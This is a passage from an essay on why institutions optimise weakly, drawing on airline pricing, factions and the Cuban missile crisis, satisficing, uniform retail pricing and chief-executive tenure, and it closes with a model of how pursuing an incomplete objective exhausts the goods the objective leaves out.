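| Business travellers' surplus | −23% |
| Total welfare | −6% |

Early fares fell because the airline stopped exaggerating early demand, so leisure travellers gained. Business travellers, who tend to book late, paid more because the airline charged higher fares near departure and had fewer seats left. Passengers as a whole lost more than the airline gained. In the version they published in 2024, Hortaçsu and colleagues also found that a single rational decision-maker would set prices that lowered welfare.

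The 14 per cent is not a clean measure of coordination costs, because the imaginary decision-maker also has better estimates of demand and a better pricing method, either of which might raise revenue even in a firm with no departments. The simulation covers only routes with at most two flights a day, because the calculation becomes unmanageable on busier ones. The airline may also have had reasons for charging low fares. Walsh reports Natan's suggestion that it might want to build customer loyalty or avoid attention from regulators. If so, the airline gave up some of the missing revenue to pursue another objective.

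The study also does not show that these costs grow with size, since it compares one large airline with an ideal and includes no results from small airlines. Job advertisements collected for the study show the same division between pricing and revenue management at recently founded airlines, low-cost carriers, hotels and cruise lines.

### Specialists, routines and machines

Firms accept these costs because dividing the work has large benefits. *Effort Complementarity and Firm Size* (2013) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that workers who specialise need to learn fewer skills. The thesis also summarises Becker and Murphy's 1992 work, which weighs these gains against the cost of combining the specialists' work. On this view, a firm may take on more specialists, despite the added coordination problems, because the gains outweigh the costs.

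In Coase's view, markets can also coordinate specialists, so the division of labour does not by itself explain large firms. He thought the telephone and the telegraph would help firms grow by making it cheaper to direct distant work. But he noted that the telephone also makes it easier to deal with outside suppliers, and firms will shrink if that effect is greater. The size of firms is therefore an unreliable guide to how well people can coordinate.

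Routines reduce the number of messages that people have to send. In airline pricing, for example, the crude shortcut that causes so much trouble also lets an airline set fares for hundreds of thousands of flights every day. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that choosing fares and seat allocations together for even the smallest flight in their data would mean searching more than 10^1000 combinations, which even a perfectly united committee could not do.

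Software also avoids the loss in Williamson's model. A rule that passes through six managers may have changed by the time it reaches the check-in desk, but a computer applies the same code to every flight. It also repeats any mistake in that code, so the airline's program ignores substitution between flights everywhere. The code has hardly changed in 25 years.

### Speed, fit and total effect

Coordination costs could weaken an institution by slowing it down, making its decisions fit together badly, or reducing how much it achieves in total.

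The evidence on speed is mixed. The airline's program recalculates fares daily, which is fast for a business of that size. But it chooses from a short menu of fares, which are sometimes more than $100 apart. According to Walsh, when the airline would like to raise a fare by $100, it does so only about 20 per cent of the time, because the next fare up is often too high. Much of this rigidity comes from the booking systems that airlines share with travel agents, not from internal coordination. The evidence of slowness is clearer for changes to the system itself. Hortaçsu and colleagues attribute the lasting division between departments partly to organisational inertia and partly to limits on computing.

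The evidence on fit is much stronger. At the airline, one department drew up fares that contradicted another's estimates, and the second department falsified its forecasts to compensate. Correcting only one of these errors made matters worse. The airline, like Google in the earlier example, has low relative coherence.

Williamson's equation also shows that a larger firm can achieve more in total while wasting a larger share of its effort. In the example above, an eighth level makes the firm unprofitable, but it also increases the number of production workers from 15,625 to 78,125. Only 48 per cent of what the top manager intends now reaches them, so they do as much work as about 37,000 perfectly directed people would. That is four and a half times the seven-level firm's equivalent of 8,300.

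In this model, adding a level reduces the total only if *a* times *s* is less than 1. With five subordinates to a manager, each handover would have to lose more than 80 per cent of the superior's intent. Real organisations could reach that point if new staff got in each other's way, which the model leaves out. Otherwise, control loss makes growth expensive, but the larger organisation is still more powerful than the smaller one. A firm has to stop growing when growth is no longer profitable, but a state can raise taxes and add the eighth level anyway.

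## Factions and conflicting goals inside institutions

A larger state also contains more groups of officials who want different things. Coordination takes effort even among people with the same aims, as it did at the airline, but in many institutions people's aims conflict. A *faction* is a group inside an institution that uses the institution's resources, such as its money, staff or authority, to pursue its own aims.

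Outsiders can easily mistake a misunderstanding for a faction. Suppose a bakery's sales team promises customers 500 cakes for Saturday and the kitchen bakes 300. If nobody passed on the order, a phone call would fix the problem. If the kitchen staff thought that 200 customers would never collect their cakes, the two teams could settle that by looking at last year's figures. The kitchen is a faction only if its staff knew the order was real and baked 300 because their bonus depends on using little flour. In that case, better communication would not help.

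Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, warn against confusing conflicts over goals with conflicts over beliefs. People who share a goal can still disagree fiercely about how to reach it, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences, so a heated argument does not prove that their goals conflict. They cite Thompson and Tuden's earlier suggestion that people who agree on goals but not on facts will mostly try to persuade each other, while those who agree on facts but not on goals will bargain.

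### The firm as a coalition

In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how managers make decisions in practice, described the large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others. A small firm may follow its owner's wishes, but a large one has no single set of wishes to follow because, as Cyert and March put it, people have goals but "collectivities of people do not". March described the chief executive as a kind of political broker who cannot end the conflicts with payments alone.

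The members of the coalition never fully settle their differences. Cyert and March called the result the *quasi-resolution of conflict*. Suppose a furniture maker's sales team wants to offer chairs in twenty colours, its factory wants long runs of a single colour, and its finance department wants very little stock in the warehouse. The firm can't have all of these at once. Its managers could work out how much extra stock each new colour is worth, but they would have to decide whose wishes matter more. Instead they set a minimum standard for each goal and deal with whichever one the firm is currently failing to meet.

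Cyert and March called this *sequential attention to goals*. In spring, for example, customers complain, so the firm adds colours. By summer the factory's costs are too high, so the firm drops some. In autumn the managers empty the warehouse, and by winter customers are complaining about delays. Each decision makes sense given the problem at hand, but after a year the firm may be back where it started, much like Grace's imagined system with its circular preferences about fruit. A prosperous firm can hide the conflict by renting a bigger warehouse and keeping everyone fairly happy, but the disagreements return when money runs short.

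A firm that works like this will be weak at pursuing any overall objective, but its side effects may still go unnoticed for a long time. If the factory cuts costs by using cheaper varnish, nobody has the job of comparing the savings with the harm from the fumes. The firm responds to whoever is causing it trouble at the moment, so neighbours can get the varnish changed only if they can make enough trouble by complaining.

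The political scientist Graham Allison applied these ideas to governments. In his account, the US Air Force insisted on keeping its share of the military budget as well as the amount. President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share, and its angry reaction puzzled many civilians in the Defense Department.

### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

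A group can also contradict itself when its members all want the same thing. Suppose three directors agree that their bakery should open a new shop if the street has enough customers and the firm can afford the lease, and not otherwise. They vote on each question separately:

| Director | Enough customers? | Affordable lease? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
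| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but as a group the directors accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond this example and beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that let each member hold any consistent set of views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question only by the members' answers to that question, using the same rule for every question. When the questions are connected as these are, no such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The proof doesn't require the voters to be people, so it would also apply to AI agents that disagree and vote.

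The directors have to give something up to be sure of avoiding contradictions. They could let Asha decide everything, which ends equal voting. They could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, but then the shop opens against the wishes of two of the three directors. They could vote only on whether to open the shop, but then they have no agreed reason to give the bank or to guide their next decision. They could require unanimity, but that would leave both conditions and the decision to open the shop unsettled.

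Another solution is to reduce the kind of disagreement that causes the paradox. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. No such order exists for Asha, Ben and Carla. A firm could make one more likely by appointing directors who think alike, though it might then miss some mistakes that a more varied board would notice.

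Voting on the conditions can even lead a group to adopt a plan that none of its members supports, without any faction being involved. Suppose the shop also needs an experienced manager, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the shop opens although all three directors think it should not.

Factions can exploit the choice of procedure, however. If Asha wants the shop for reasons of her own, she should propose a vote on the conditions, and if Ben wants to stop it, he should propose a vote on the shop itself. Bendor and Hammond make a similar point about hierarchies, where an organisation's structure affects which options officials compare and in what order. They cite Schilling's study of a proposal to reorganise the US armed forces by type of war. The Navy and the Air Force would have argued about nuclear missiles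 within one command, while the Air Force's internal dispute over tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a dispute between commands. Both disputes would have continued, but the reorganisation might have changed their outcomes.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

The way an institution pays its staff can also create conflicting aims. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the principal-agent problem in jobs with several tasks, some of them hard to measure.

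Suppose a baker is content to work an eight-hour day and doesn't mind whether he spends it baking or cleaning the ovens. The owner can count loaves but can't easily check how clean the ovens are. If she offers a bonus of £1 a loaf and he bakes ten loaves an hour, every hour he moves from cleaning to baking earns him another £10. Cutting the bonus to 10p doesn't solve the problem, because he still gains £1 an hour by neglecting the ovens. With no bonus, he has no reason to prefer baking, so he will divide his day as the owner asks.

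In symbols, let *t₁* be the time he spends baking, *t₂* the time he spends cleaning, *w* his fixed wage and *b* the bonus for an hour's baking. The baker chooses his hours to make the following as large as possible, where *C* is the cost to him of working a day of a given length:

w + b·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Suppose a baker is paid a bonus for each hour of baking but not for cleaning, and the cost of his effort depends only on the total hours he works. Moving an hour from cleaning to baking then raises his pay at no extra cost to him, so any positive bonus leads him to stop cleaning. If the owner badly needs clean ovens, her best choice may be a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom can thus explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

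The result is less extreme under other assumptions. If the baker gets bored of baking, or if dirty ovens soon reduce the number of loaves, he will do some cleaning anyway. The owner could also pay one person by the loaf to bake and another a fixed wage to clean. This protects the cleaning, but the bakery then has two workers with different interests, and the baker no longer has a reason to avoid making a mess.

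Weak incentives may be a sign of an institution that optimises well, because the owner drops the bonus to get more of what she wants, which includes clean ovens. A firm with weak incentives does pursue its measured target less hard and do less damage to everything else, which seems to support the severity claim. But weak incentives protect only what somebody in charge cares about. If the owner doesn't mind the smoke from her chimney, paying the baker a fixed wage will not reduce it.

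### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and a group of advisers called the ExCom deliberated for about a week and decided on a naval blockade. The Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles. Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains these events in three ways. The case is a hard test for any theory of factions, because a small group facing a possible nuclear war has unusually strong reasons to act together.

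The usual explanation treats each government as a *unitary actor*, a single person who weighs the options and picks the best. On this view, the United States chose a blockade because doing nothing looked weak, diplomacy would give the Soviet Union time to finish the missile sites in Cuba, and an invasion or air strike would kill Soviet soldiers. A blockade put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but left him time to retreat. The Soviet Union had sent more missiles, and more expensive ones, than it needed to defend Cuba, so by the same reasoning it probably wanted to correct its disadvantage in nuclear weapons.

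This explanation leaves out many details, and Allison attributes a lot of them to organisational *routines*. Governments consist of organisations that mostly do what they have already practised. Soviet crews in Cuba, for instance, laid out their anti-aircraft missiles in the same pattern they used around nuclear missile sites at home, which helped an American analyst guess that nuclear missiles were coming.

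On 4 October the American committee that approved spy flights decided to send one over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until the 14th. The State Department feared losing a plane and pressed for less risky methods, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly. The State Department's objection may have been an honest disagreement about risk. The dispute over pilots was a conflict between factions, since each organisation wanted control of this flight and future ones.

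The Air Force also shaped the options. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead planned as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and artillery near the US naval base at Guantánamo. Its planners argued that they needed heavy bombing because the missiles were "mobile". In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. The surgical strike became an option again, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

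The Navy wanted to run the blockade its own way. According to published accounts, Kennedy ordered the ships to wait closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have more time to think. Allison inferred from the time and place of the first boarding that the Navy had not moved the ships, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative. In his account, the head of the Navy waved a manual of regulations at the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions.

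Allison's remaining explanation is *bargaining* among senior officials. They have different jobs, interests and allies, so what the government does may be a compromise that nobody intended. Explaining a decision this way means looking at who argued for which option and why, and at political pressures such as the coming congressional elections, which the unitary-actor explanation leaves out.

### What the critics corrected

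Bendor and Hammond argue that bargaining explains little about the choice of the blockade. They found hardly any vote-trading, leaks to the press or splitting the difference in Allison's own evidence. Kennedy and his closest associates seem to have got the option they preferred, so the blockade was not an unintended compromise. The president had appointed his senior officials and could dismiss them. Historians later learned that he had privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey without telling most of the ExCom.

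Bendor and Hammond also think Allison underestimated the unitary actor model. His version assumes a state with a single goal and no uncertainty, and largely ignores how each side would react to the other. Later conferences between American and Soviet participants tended to confirm that the nuclear balance mattered to the Soviet leaders, but Bendor and Hammond see no reason why those leaders could not also have wanted to protect Cuba.

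A state without factions may have good reasons to behave inconsistently. In one example, the United States chooses between careful and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to send missiles. If the Americans always inspect carefully, the Soviets will send none, and the effort is wasted. If the Americans relax, the Soviets will send missiles. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, so each does best by being unpredictable. An observer might mistake the resulting changes in policy for evidence of factions.

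Routines don't necessarily make an organisation clumsy. Without them, the United States could hardly have found the missiles in Cuba or organised a blockade in a few days. Allison compared the government with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker, and by that standard the bureaucracy mostly got in Kennedy's way. But it was very capable compared with one ordinary person.

In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book, which Allison revised with Philip Zelikow. He concluded that it still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unsolved.

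After these corrections, the case that factions mattered is strongest where organisations gathered information, drew up plans and carried them out, and weakest at the top, where Kennedy chose between the plans. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl that found a similar pattern in other decisions, with bureaucratic politics flourishing mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view about it.

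### When division restrains an institution

Factions are most likely to block an extreme plan when it needs several groups to cooperate, each group can refuse, and all of them find the status quo acceptable. If a war requires money from the legislature, troops from the army and bases from an ally, any one of the three can stop it.

The air strike is a less reassuring example. The Air Force helped prevent an attack on Cuba, but only because it asked for a strike so large that Kennedy turned it down. If he had been determined to bomb the missiles in the first week, the only plan available would have been far more destructive than the one he wanted.

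The power to refuse also allows existing harm to continue. Allison observed that organisations keep programmes going well after the costs exceed the benefits, because the people who run them have a stake in them. A ministry that can veto a new dam can usually also veto the closure of an old one that floods the valley every spring.

Some kinds of division make an institution stronger. When the US Navy was developing its Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on a key component. If each team has a probability *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one of *n* teams does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three teams that each have an even chance, that is 87.5 per cent. Disagreement between professions can also produce new ideas. Bendor and Hammond mention the environmental analysts who joined the US Army Corps of Engineers and asked questions about water projects that were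 routine in their own field but seemed alien to the engineers.

Factions that cooperate can also do more damage than a united leadership would. Suppose three ministers each want a dam in their own region. Each dam would benefit its own region by £5 million and cost each of the other two £3 million in taxes. If the ministers vote on each dam separately, every dam loses two to one. But if two of them agree to support each other's dams, both dams pass, and each of their regions gains £2 million. The third region loses £6 million, so the three regions together are £2 million worse off. A cabinet that cared equally about all three regions would have built neither dam.

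This kind of trading is likely when each faction cares most about something different and much of the cost falls on people with no say in the deal. Separate budgets make it harder, since a minister who must pay for the whole dam from regional funds will not want one that costs more than it brings in.

When factions all depend on one leader for promotion, they may compete to show the most zeal for the same goal. This is most dangerous when the leader rewards promises without checking results. Each faction then gains by promising more than its rivals, and anyone who recommends caution risks looking disloyal. This happened among provincial leaders in China's Great Leap famine. The competition can push an institution further than its leader originally intended.

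A single faction may also take over the whole institution. This is easiest when one office controls appointments, money and armed force, and when the other factions can't appeal to courts, voters or outside allies. After a military coup, the officers in charge may control the police, the tax revenue and the newspapers as well as the army. A state that for decades was too divided to act can then put most of its resources behind one group's aims.

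## Satisficing and short tenures

An institution united behind one aim may still stop looking for better ways to achieve it once it finds one that works. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied decision-making in organisations, called this *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. He set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and used the word in another paper the following year.

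Economists at the time usually imagined a decision-maker who knows every option, knows what each would lead to, can rank all the results and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He described a much simpler procedure:

1. Set a standard that divides satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
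3. Take the first option whose possible results all meet the standard.
4. If satisfactory options were easy to find, raise the standard next time. If they were hard to find, lower it or start considering other options.

In Simon's example, a man selling his house considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Even if he would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, Simon argued, he may never have both offers to choose between, because he has to answer each buyer before the next one arrives. And if extra money above $15,000 matters less and less to him, treating all higher prices as equally good is a fair approximation.

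Satisficing can take far less effort than optimising. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. He then looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position, and checked the opponent's replies to those. In each of the two positions he tested, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Simon called this changing standard the *aspiration level*. It stops a seller from accepting a poor price in a booming market or waiting for ever in a bad one. Simon thought that more persistent decision-makers would respond to failure mainly by widening their search, and less persistent ones mainly by lowering their standard. Persistence is usually good for a firm, but it can put outsiders at risk. A struggling factory that refuses to accept lower profits may consider ways of disposing of waste that it never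 thought about in better years.

Simon also allowed for several standards at once. A person choosing a job may want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, but have no way to combine these into a single score. A job is satisfactory if it meets all three standards. The furniture maker in the earlier example judges its plans by several minimum standards, none of which covers varnish fumes.

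Satisficing can be strong optimisation. If a baker examines 1,000 delivery routes in random order and accepts the first one in the best tenth, she will look at about ten routes on average and score at least 3.3 bits of optimisation. If she insists on the best hundredth, she will look at about 90 and score at least 6.6. Each extra bit roughly doubles the search. A firm that has high standards and can search with little effort can therefore be a strong optimiser without looking for the best plan. Even a firm with low standards may do harm, since the first adequate plan it finds may be destructive.

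### Telling satisficing from optimising

Someone who optimises carefully will also stop searching early. If another hour spent comparing flour suppliers costs the baker £20 and she expects it to save her £5, her best choice is to stop, even though she hasn't found the cheapest flour.

To optimise, she has to estimate how much she would save by searching further, whereas to satisfice she needs only a standard and some memory of how easy it has been to meet. Simon accepted that anyone who could measure both the benefit of new options and what it takes to find them could work out how long it is best to keep searching. But he argued that people generally do not know what finding new options will take, and often have no settled way to weigh one goal against another.

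But satisficing and optimising can look almost the same from outside, as Simon's own mathematics shows. He worked out the lowest price a house seller should accept today if she knew how likely each offer was on every future day. It equals the amount she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and chooses well from then on.

Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, every price between £100,000 and £200,000 is equally likely, and she has to sell by the third day. On the third day she must take whatever she is offered, which will be £150,000 on average, so on the second day she should accept anything above £150,000. Half of the second day's offers will be above that, and these average £175,000. She can therefore expect £162,500 on average if she refuses the first day's offer, so that is the lowest price she should accept on the first day.

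The lowest price she will accept falls from £162,500 to £150,000, and then she will take any offer. A seller who knew none of these probabilities might well also start high and lower her price after each day without an acceptable offer. An observer who saw only the falling price could not tell the two sellers apart, and an economist could describe almost any satisficer as an optimiser by assuming the right search costs.

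Many economists did not think the difference mattered. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that distinguished figures, including Milton Friedman, treated research into how people actually decide as separate from economics. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he separated behaviour that suits a person's goals and circumstances, however the person arrived at it, from behaviour that results from sensible deliberation. On the first view, the two house sellers are equally rational if they do the same thing.

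The two sellers act alike only until circumstances change. If the informed seller learns that she has a fourth day, she will raise her first-day price at once, to about £169,500. The other seller may change nothing until she has seen some offers. Institutions that satisfice should likewise respond slowly to news of a better method and quickly to their own failures, a pattern that an outsider can look for.

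### One price in every shop

Supermarkets are a good test because their prices are public and a chain can change them cheaply. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) used checkout scanner data to compare prices across stores in the same chain. Most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charged nearly the same prices at every store, even though customers and competition varied widely between stores.

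DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how strongly each store's customers responded to price, then calculated the most profitable prices. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year.

A small example shows where such a loss comes from. Suppose a bakery has two shops, and a loaf costs £1 to make. At a price of *p* pounds, the shop in a poor district sells 300 − 100*p* loaves a day and the shop in a rich district sells 400 − 100*p*. The best prices are £2 in the poor district and £2.50 in the rich one, which give a total profit of £325 a day. If the bakery has to charge the same price in both shops, its best choice is £2.25, and its profit is £312.50. The price is 25p off in each shop, but the bakery loses less than 4 per cent of its profit. A mistake that costs this little can easily last for years, because the firm still makes good money and nothing forces the owner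 to look for the error.

The chains did better at setting their overall level of prices. Average prices differed between chains broadly as DellaVigna and Gentzkow's calculations predicted. A chain whose customers were less sensitive to price generally charged more, but it did not make the same adjustment between its own stores. This is roughly what one would expect from firms that search until their profits are good enough and then stop.

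DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several other possible explanations, mainly two that people in the industry often mentioned, managerial inertia and concern about the brand's image. Inertia is close to satisficing. Concern about the brand is different, because a chain may reasonably fear that customers will resent paying more than people in the next town, and an estimate based on current sales would not include the resulting loss of trade.

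Uniform prices can also soften competition. A chain committed to one national price will not cut prices in a single contested town, so its rivals there have less reason to cut theirs. Local pricing also requires analysts, experiments and software. If these cost the median chain more than $16 million a year, uniform pricing would be more profitable. So the $16 million is the shortfall from an ideal profit, and only part of it, perhaps a small part, reflects a failure to look for a better policy.

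Whatever the cause, a chain that pursues profit less carefully than it might can harm some of its customers. In the bakery example, the single price saves people in the rich district 25p a loaf and costs people in the poor district an extra 25p. DellaVigna and Gentzkow likewise warn that uniform pricing may raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones. It may also keep prices from falling in a town whose economy has collapsed, because the chain sets them with its other towns in mind.

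### Leaders who expect to leave

Satisficing limits how widely an institution searches for plans. Short tenures may limit how far ahead its leaders look. If a leader has the same chance *q* of leaving every year, the probability that she is still in office after *t* years is:

(1 − q)^t

If a manager has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, the probability that she is still there in ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Suppose a project would cost her company £1 million now and bring in £5 million in ten years. If she cares only about results that arrive while she is in charge, the £5 million is worth about £540,000 to her, so she turns the project down. The same £5 million is worth about £3 million to owners who could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year on their money. The risk of leaving affects her choice as much as an interest rate of 25 per cent would.

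A 20 per cent yearly chance of leaving means an average stay of five years, which is shorter than is typical at large American companies. According to PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026), between 10 and 13 per cent of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms appointed a new chief executive each year from 2016 to 2025. At those rates, a chief executive has a 25 to 35 per cent chance of still being in office after ten years. The leader in the example would now value the £5 million at between £1.2 million and £1.7 million before interest, and might approve the project after all.

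Direct figures for tenure are consistent with this. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) gives an average of 8.5 years for a broader group of American companies in 2025, down from 9.2 years in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Nearly 40 per cent of the American chief executives who left in 2025 left within their first five years. Chen (2026), in *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker*, found a mean of 7.7 years and a median of 6.2 among chief executives who departed from 500 American companies that year. The mean is higher because a few tenures were very long.

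Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*, which covers large companies in several countries, shows that the average tenure of departing chief executives fell from 8.3 years in 2021 to 7.1 in 2025. But in an update of the index for the first half of 2026, O'Kelley and Combe report an average of 9.0 years, up from 6.6 in the same months of 2025. Only 101 chief executives left in that half-year, so a few long-serving ones can shift the average substantially.

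### What finance executives say they would do

The best-known evidence that managers neglect the long run is Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They surveyed finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, by e-mail and at a New York conference in November 2003, and 401 firms responded.

One question described a company about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Eighty per cent of the executives said their company might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five per cent said it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 per cent said it might change its accounting assumptions, such as those about pensions, although that would use no real resources. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounts but cannot easily challenge its ordinary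 business decisions. Separately, 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

Another question was about a project that would earn 16 per cent when the company's capital cost 12 per cent. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent if the company would still meet stock analysts' earnings expectations, and at 59 per cent if the project would make it just miss them.

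These answers are striking because executives have little reason to invent such faults. But Graham and colleagues point out that surveys measure beliefs, which may differ from actions. Only about 10 per cent of the people they approached responded. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were also recent, and may have made executives less willing to adjust the accounts or less willing to admit it. Many respondents believed that investors punish even a small miss severely, so they thought they were choosing the lesser evil. If they are right, a company that cuts its research budget slightly to meet a target may be choosing the best option it has.

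The survey provides even less evidence about tenure, because a manager who plans to stay for thirty years still has to report earnings every quarter. Its closest test of tenure is a comparison by the chief executive's age, and the result goes against the simple theory that shorter tenures make managers more short-sighted. Older chiefs presumably have fewer years left, yet 46 per cent of their companies said they would delay a project, compared with 59 per cent of companies with younger chiefs. The difference is only weakly significant, and age is a rough guide to how soon somebody will leave.

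The few dozen private firms in the survey did not look more patient than the public ones. Eighty-six per cent of them might cut spending to meet a target, compared with 80 per cent of public firms, so pressure from the stock market is probably not the whole explanation.

Short tenures may not make companies short-sighted, because a chief executive who owns shares can benefit from a ten-year project before it is finished. If investors expect the project to succeed, the share price rises now, and she can sell at a profit when she leaves. Investors regularly buy shares in drug developers that will have nothing to sell for years. A leader may also want a good reputation or care what happens to the company. Short tenures should therefore do the most harm when outsiders cannot tell what a project is worth, or when the leader has no stake in its later value, as is usually the case for government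 ministers.

### Harm that falls due later

Short tenures discourage some harms and encourage others, which matters for the severity claim. A leader who expects to leave within five years has little to gain from a twenty-year campaign to control an industry or conquer a neighbouring country. If such a campaign needs sacrifices at the start and brings benefits only at the end, successive leaders may all decline to begin it. A dictator who expects to rule for life does not have this reason to hold back.

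The same arithmetic makes delayed costs look small. Suppose a chemical company can treat its waste for £1 million or bury it in a cheap pit, which will leak in ten years and cost the company £5 million to clean up. A leader with a 20 per cent yearly chance of leaving expects to face only about £540,000 of that cost, so she buries the waste. The owners, who will still be there, would rather have paid for the treatment. Costs in the chemical industry often arrive this late, as they did at DuPont.

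A longer tenure would help here only because the company has to pay for the leak. If the company paid nothing and people living downstream bore all the harm, even a leader who stayed forever would have no financial reason to treat the waste. Short tenures also lead the person in charge to ignore harms that the institution itself would want to avoid.

The survey by Graham and colleagues includes both kinds of spending cut. A firm that cuts research gives up some of its future strength. Cutting maintenance may also weaken the firm, but it leaves older pipes, brakes and boilers near people who had no say in the decision. We therefore cannot tell from the leaders' impatience alone whether it makes the firm's neighbours safer.

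Leaders who are about to lose their jobs may also take extreme risks. Suppose a president will lose the next election unless he wins a war, and has a one in five chance of winning it. Defeat would do the country great harm, but he would lose office anyway, so he may prefer to fight. His short horizon makes him more dangerous than a leader with a secure position and more to lose.

### What outlasts a leader

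Short tenures affect which plans leaders choose to start much more than how long those plans last. Suppose a leader again has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, but every successor has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her plan. The chance that a successor drops the plan in a given year is then 2 per cent. The plan has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, while the leader who began it has about an 11 per cent chance of staying that long.

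Institutions have many ways to make successors keep a plan. A company's charter or a ministry's founding statute fixes its purposes and powers, and changing either usually requires a shareholder vote or a new law. A government that issues thirty-year bonds also obliges its successors to raise the money to repay them. Britain paid off the last of its First World War bonds only in 2015.

Companies also choose successors who already know the plan. O'Kelley and Combe found that 88 per cent of the chief executives who took over S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026 were internal appointments. Across the wider group that Spencer Stuart studied, 60 per cent of those hired in 2025 came from inside. An insider may have helped write the plan, and may have got the job by carrying it out well.

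In governments with a permanent civil service, most officials stay when ministers change. A new minister who will serve four years depends on officials who have run a programme for twenty, know its details and can explain why stopping it would be difficult. These officials can preserve a flood defence that no single minister would have had time to build, but also a harmful programme whose original purpose everyone has forgotten.

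Doctrine, the written principles that officers and officials learn in training, can make a policy last even longer. Nine American presidents in a row, from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush, kept to the broad aim of containing the Soviet Union. They disagreed about methods, and some served only a few years, but the policy lasted more than four decades.

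## Why weak optimisation might limit side effects

Institutions that change direction, settle for adequate plans and replace their leaders every few years can still do lasting harm. According to the severity claim, they would do much worse if they pursued their objectives harder. The argument runs as follows:

1. An institution's objective leaves out some of what people value.
2. Resources are limited, so past some point the institution can get more of what it counts only by using up what it does not count.
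3. The damage from each further step grows as the uncounted things become scarce.
4. A weak optimiser stops before it reaches the most damaging steps.

Few people would dispute that objectives leave things out, but the rest of the argument holds only under certain conditions.

### An objective with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about *L* features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). The person's welfare rises with every feature, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. Each feature also has a minimum value.

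If the robot improves its score until the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, even though the objective doesn't reward damaging it. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. That would increase its score, so it would not have finished.

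A small example shows how the damage builds up. Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to split between a counted good and an uncounted one. Its welfare is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so each extra unit of either good adds less welfare than the one before.

| Counted good | Uncounted good | Welfare | Lost in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 0.02 |
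| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.84 |

An institution that stops at 7 and 3 does about 7 per cent of the possible damage. The last unit alone accounts for 64 per cent.

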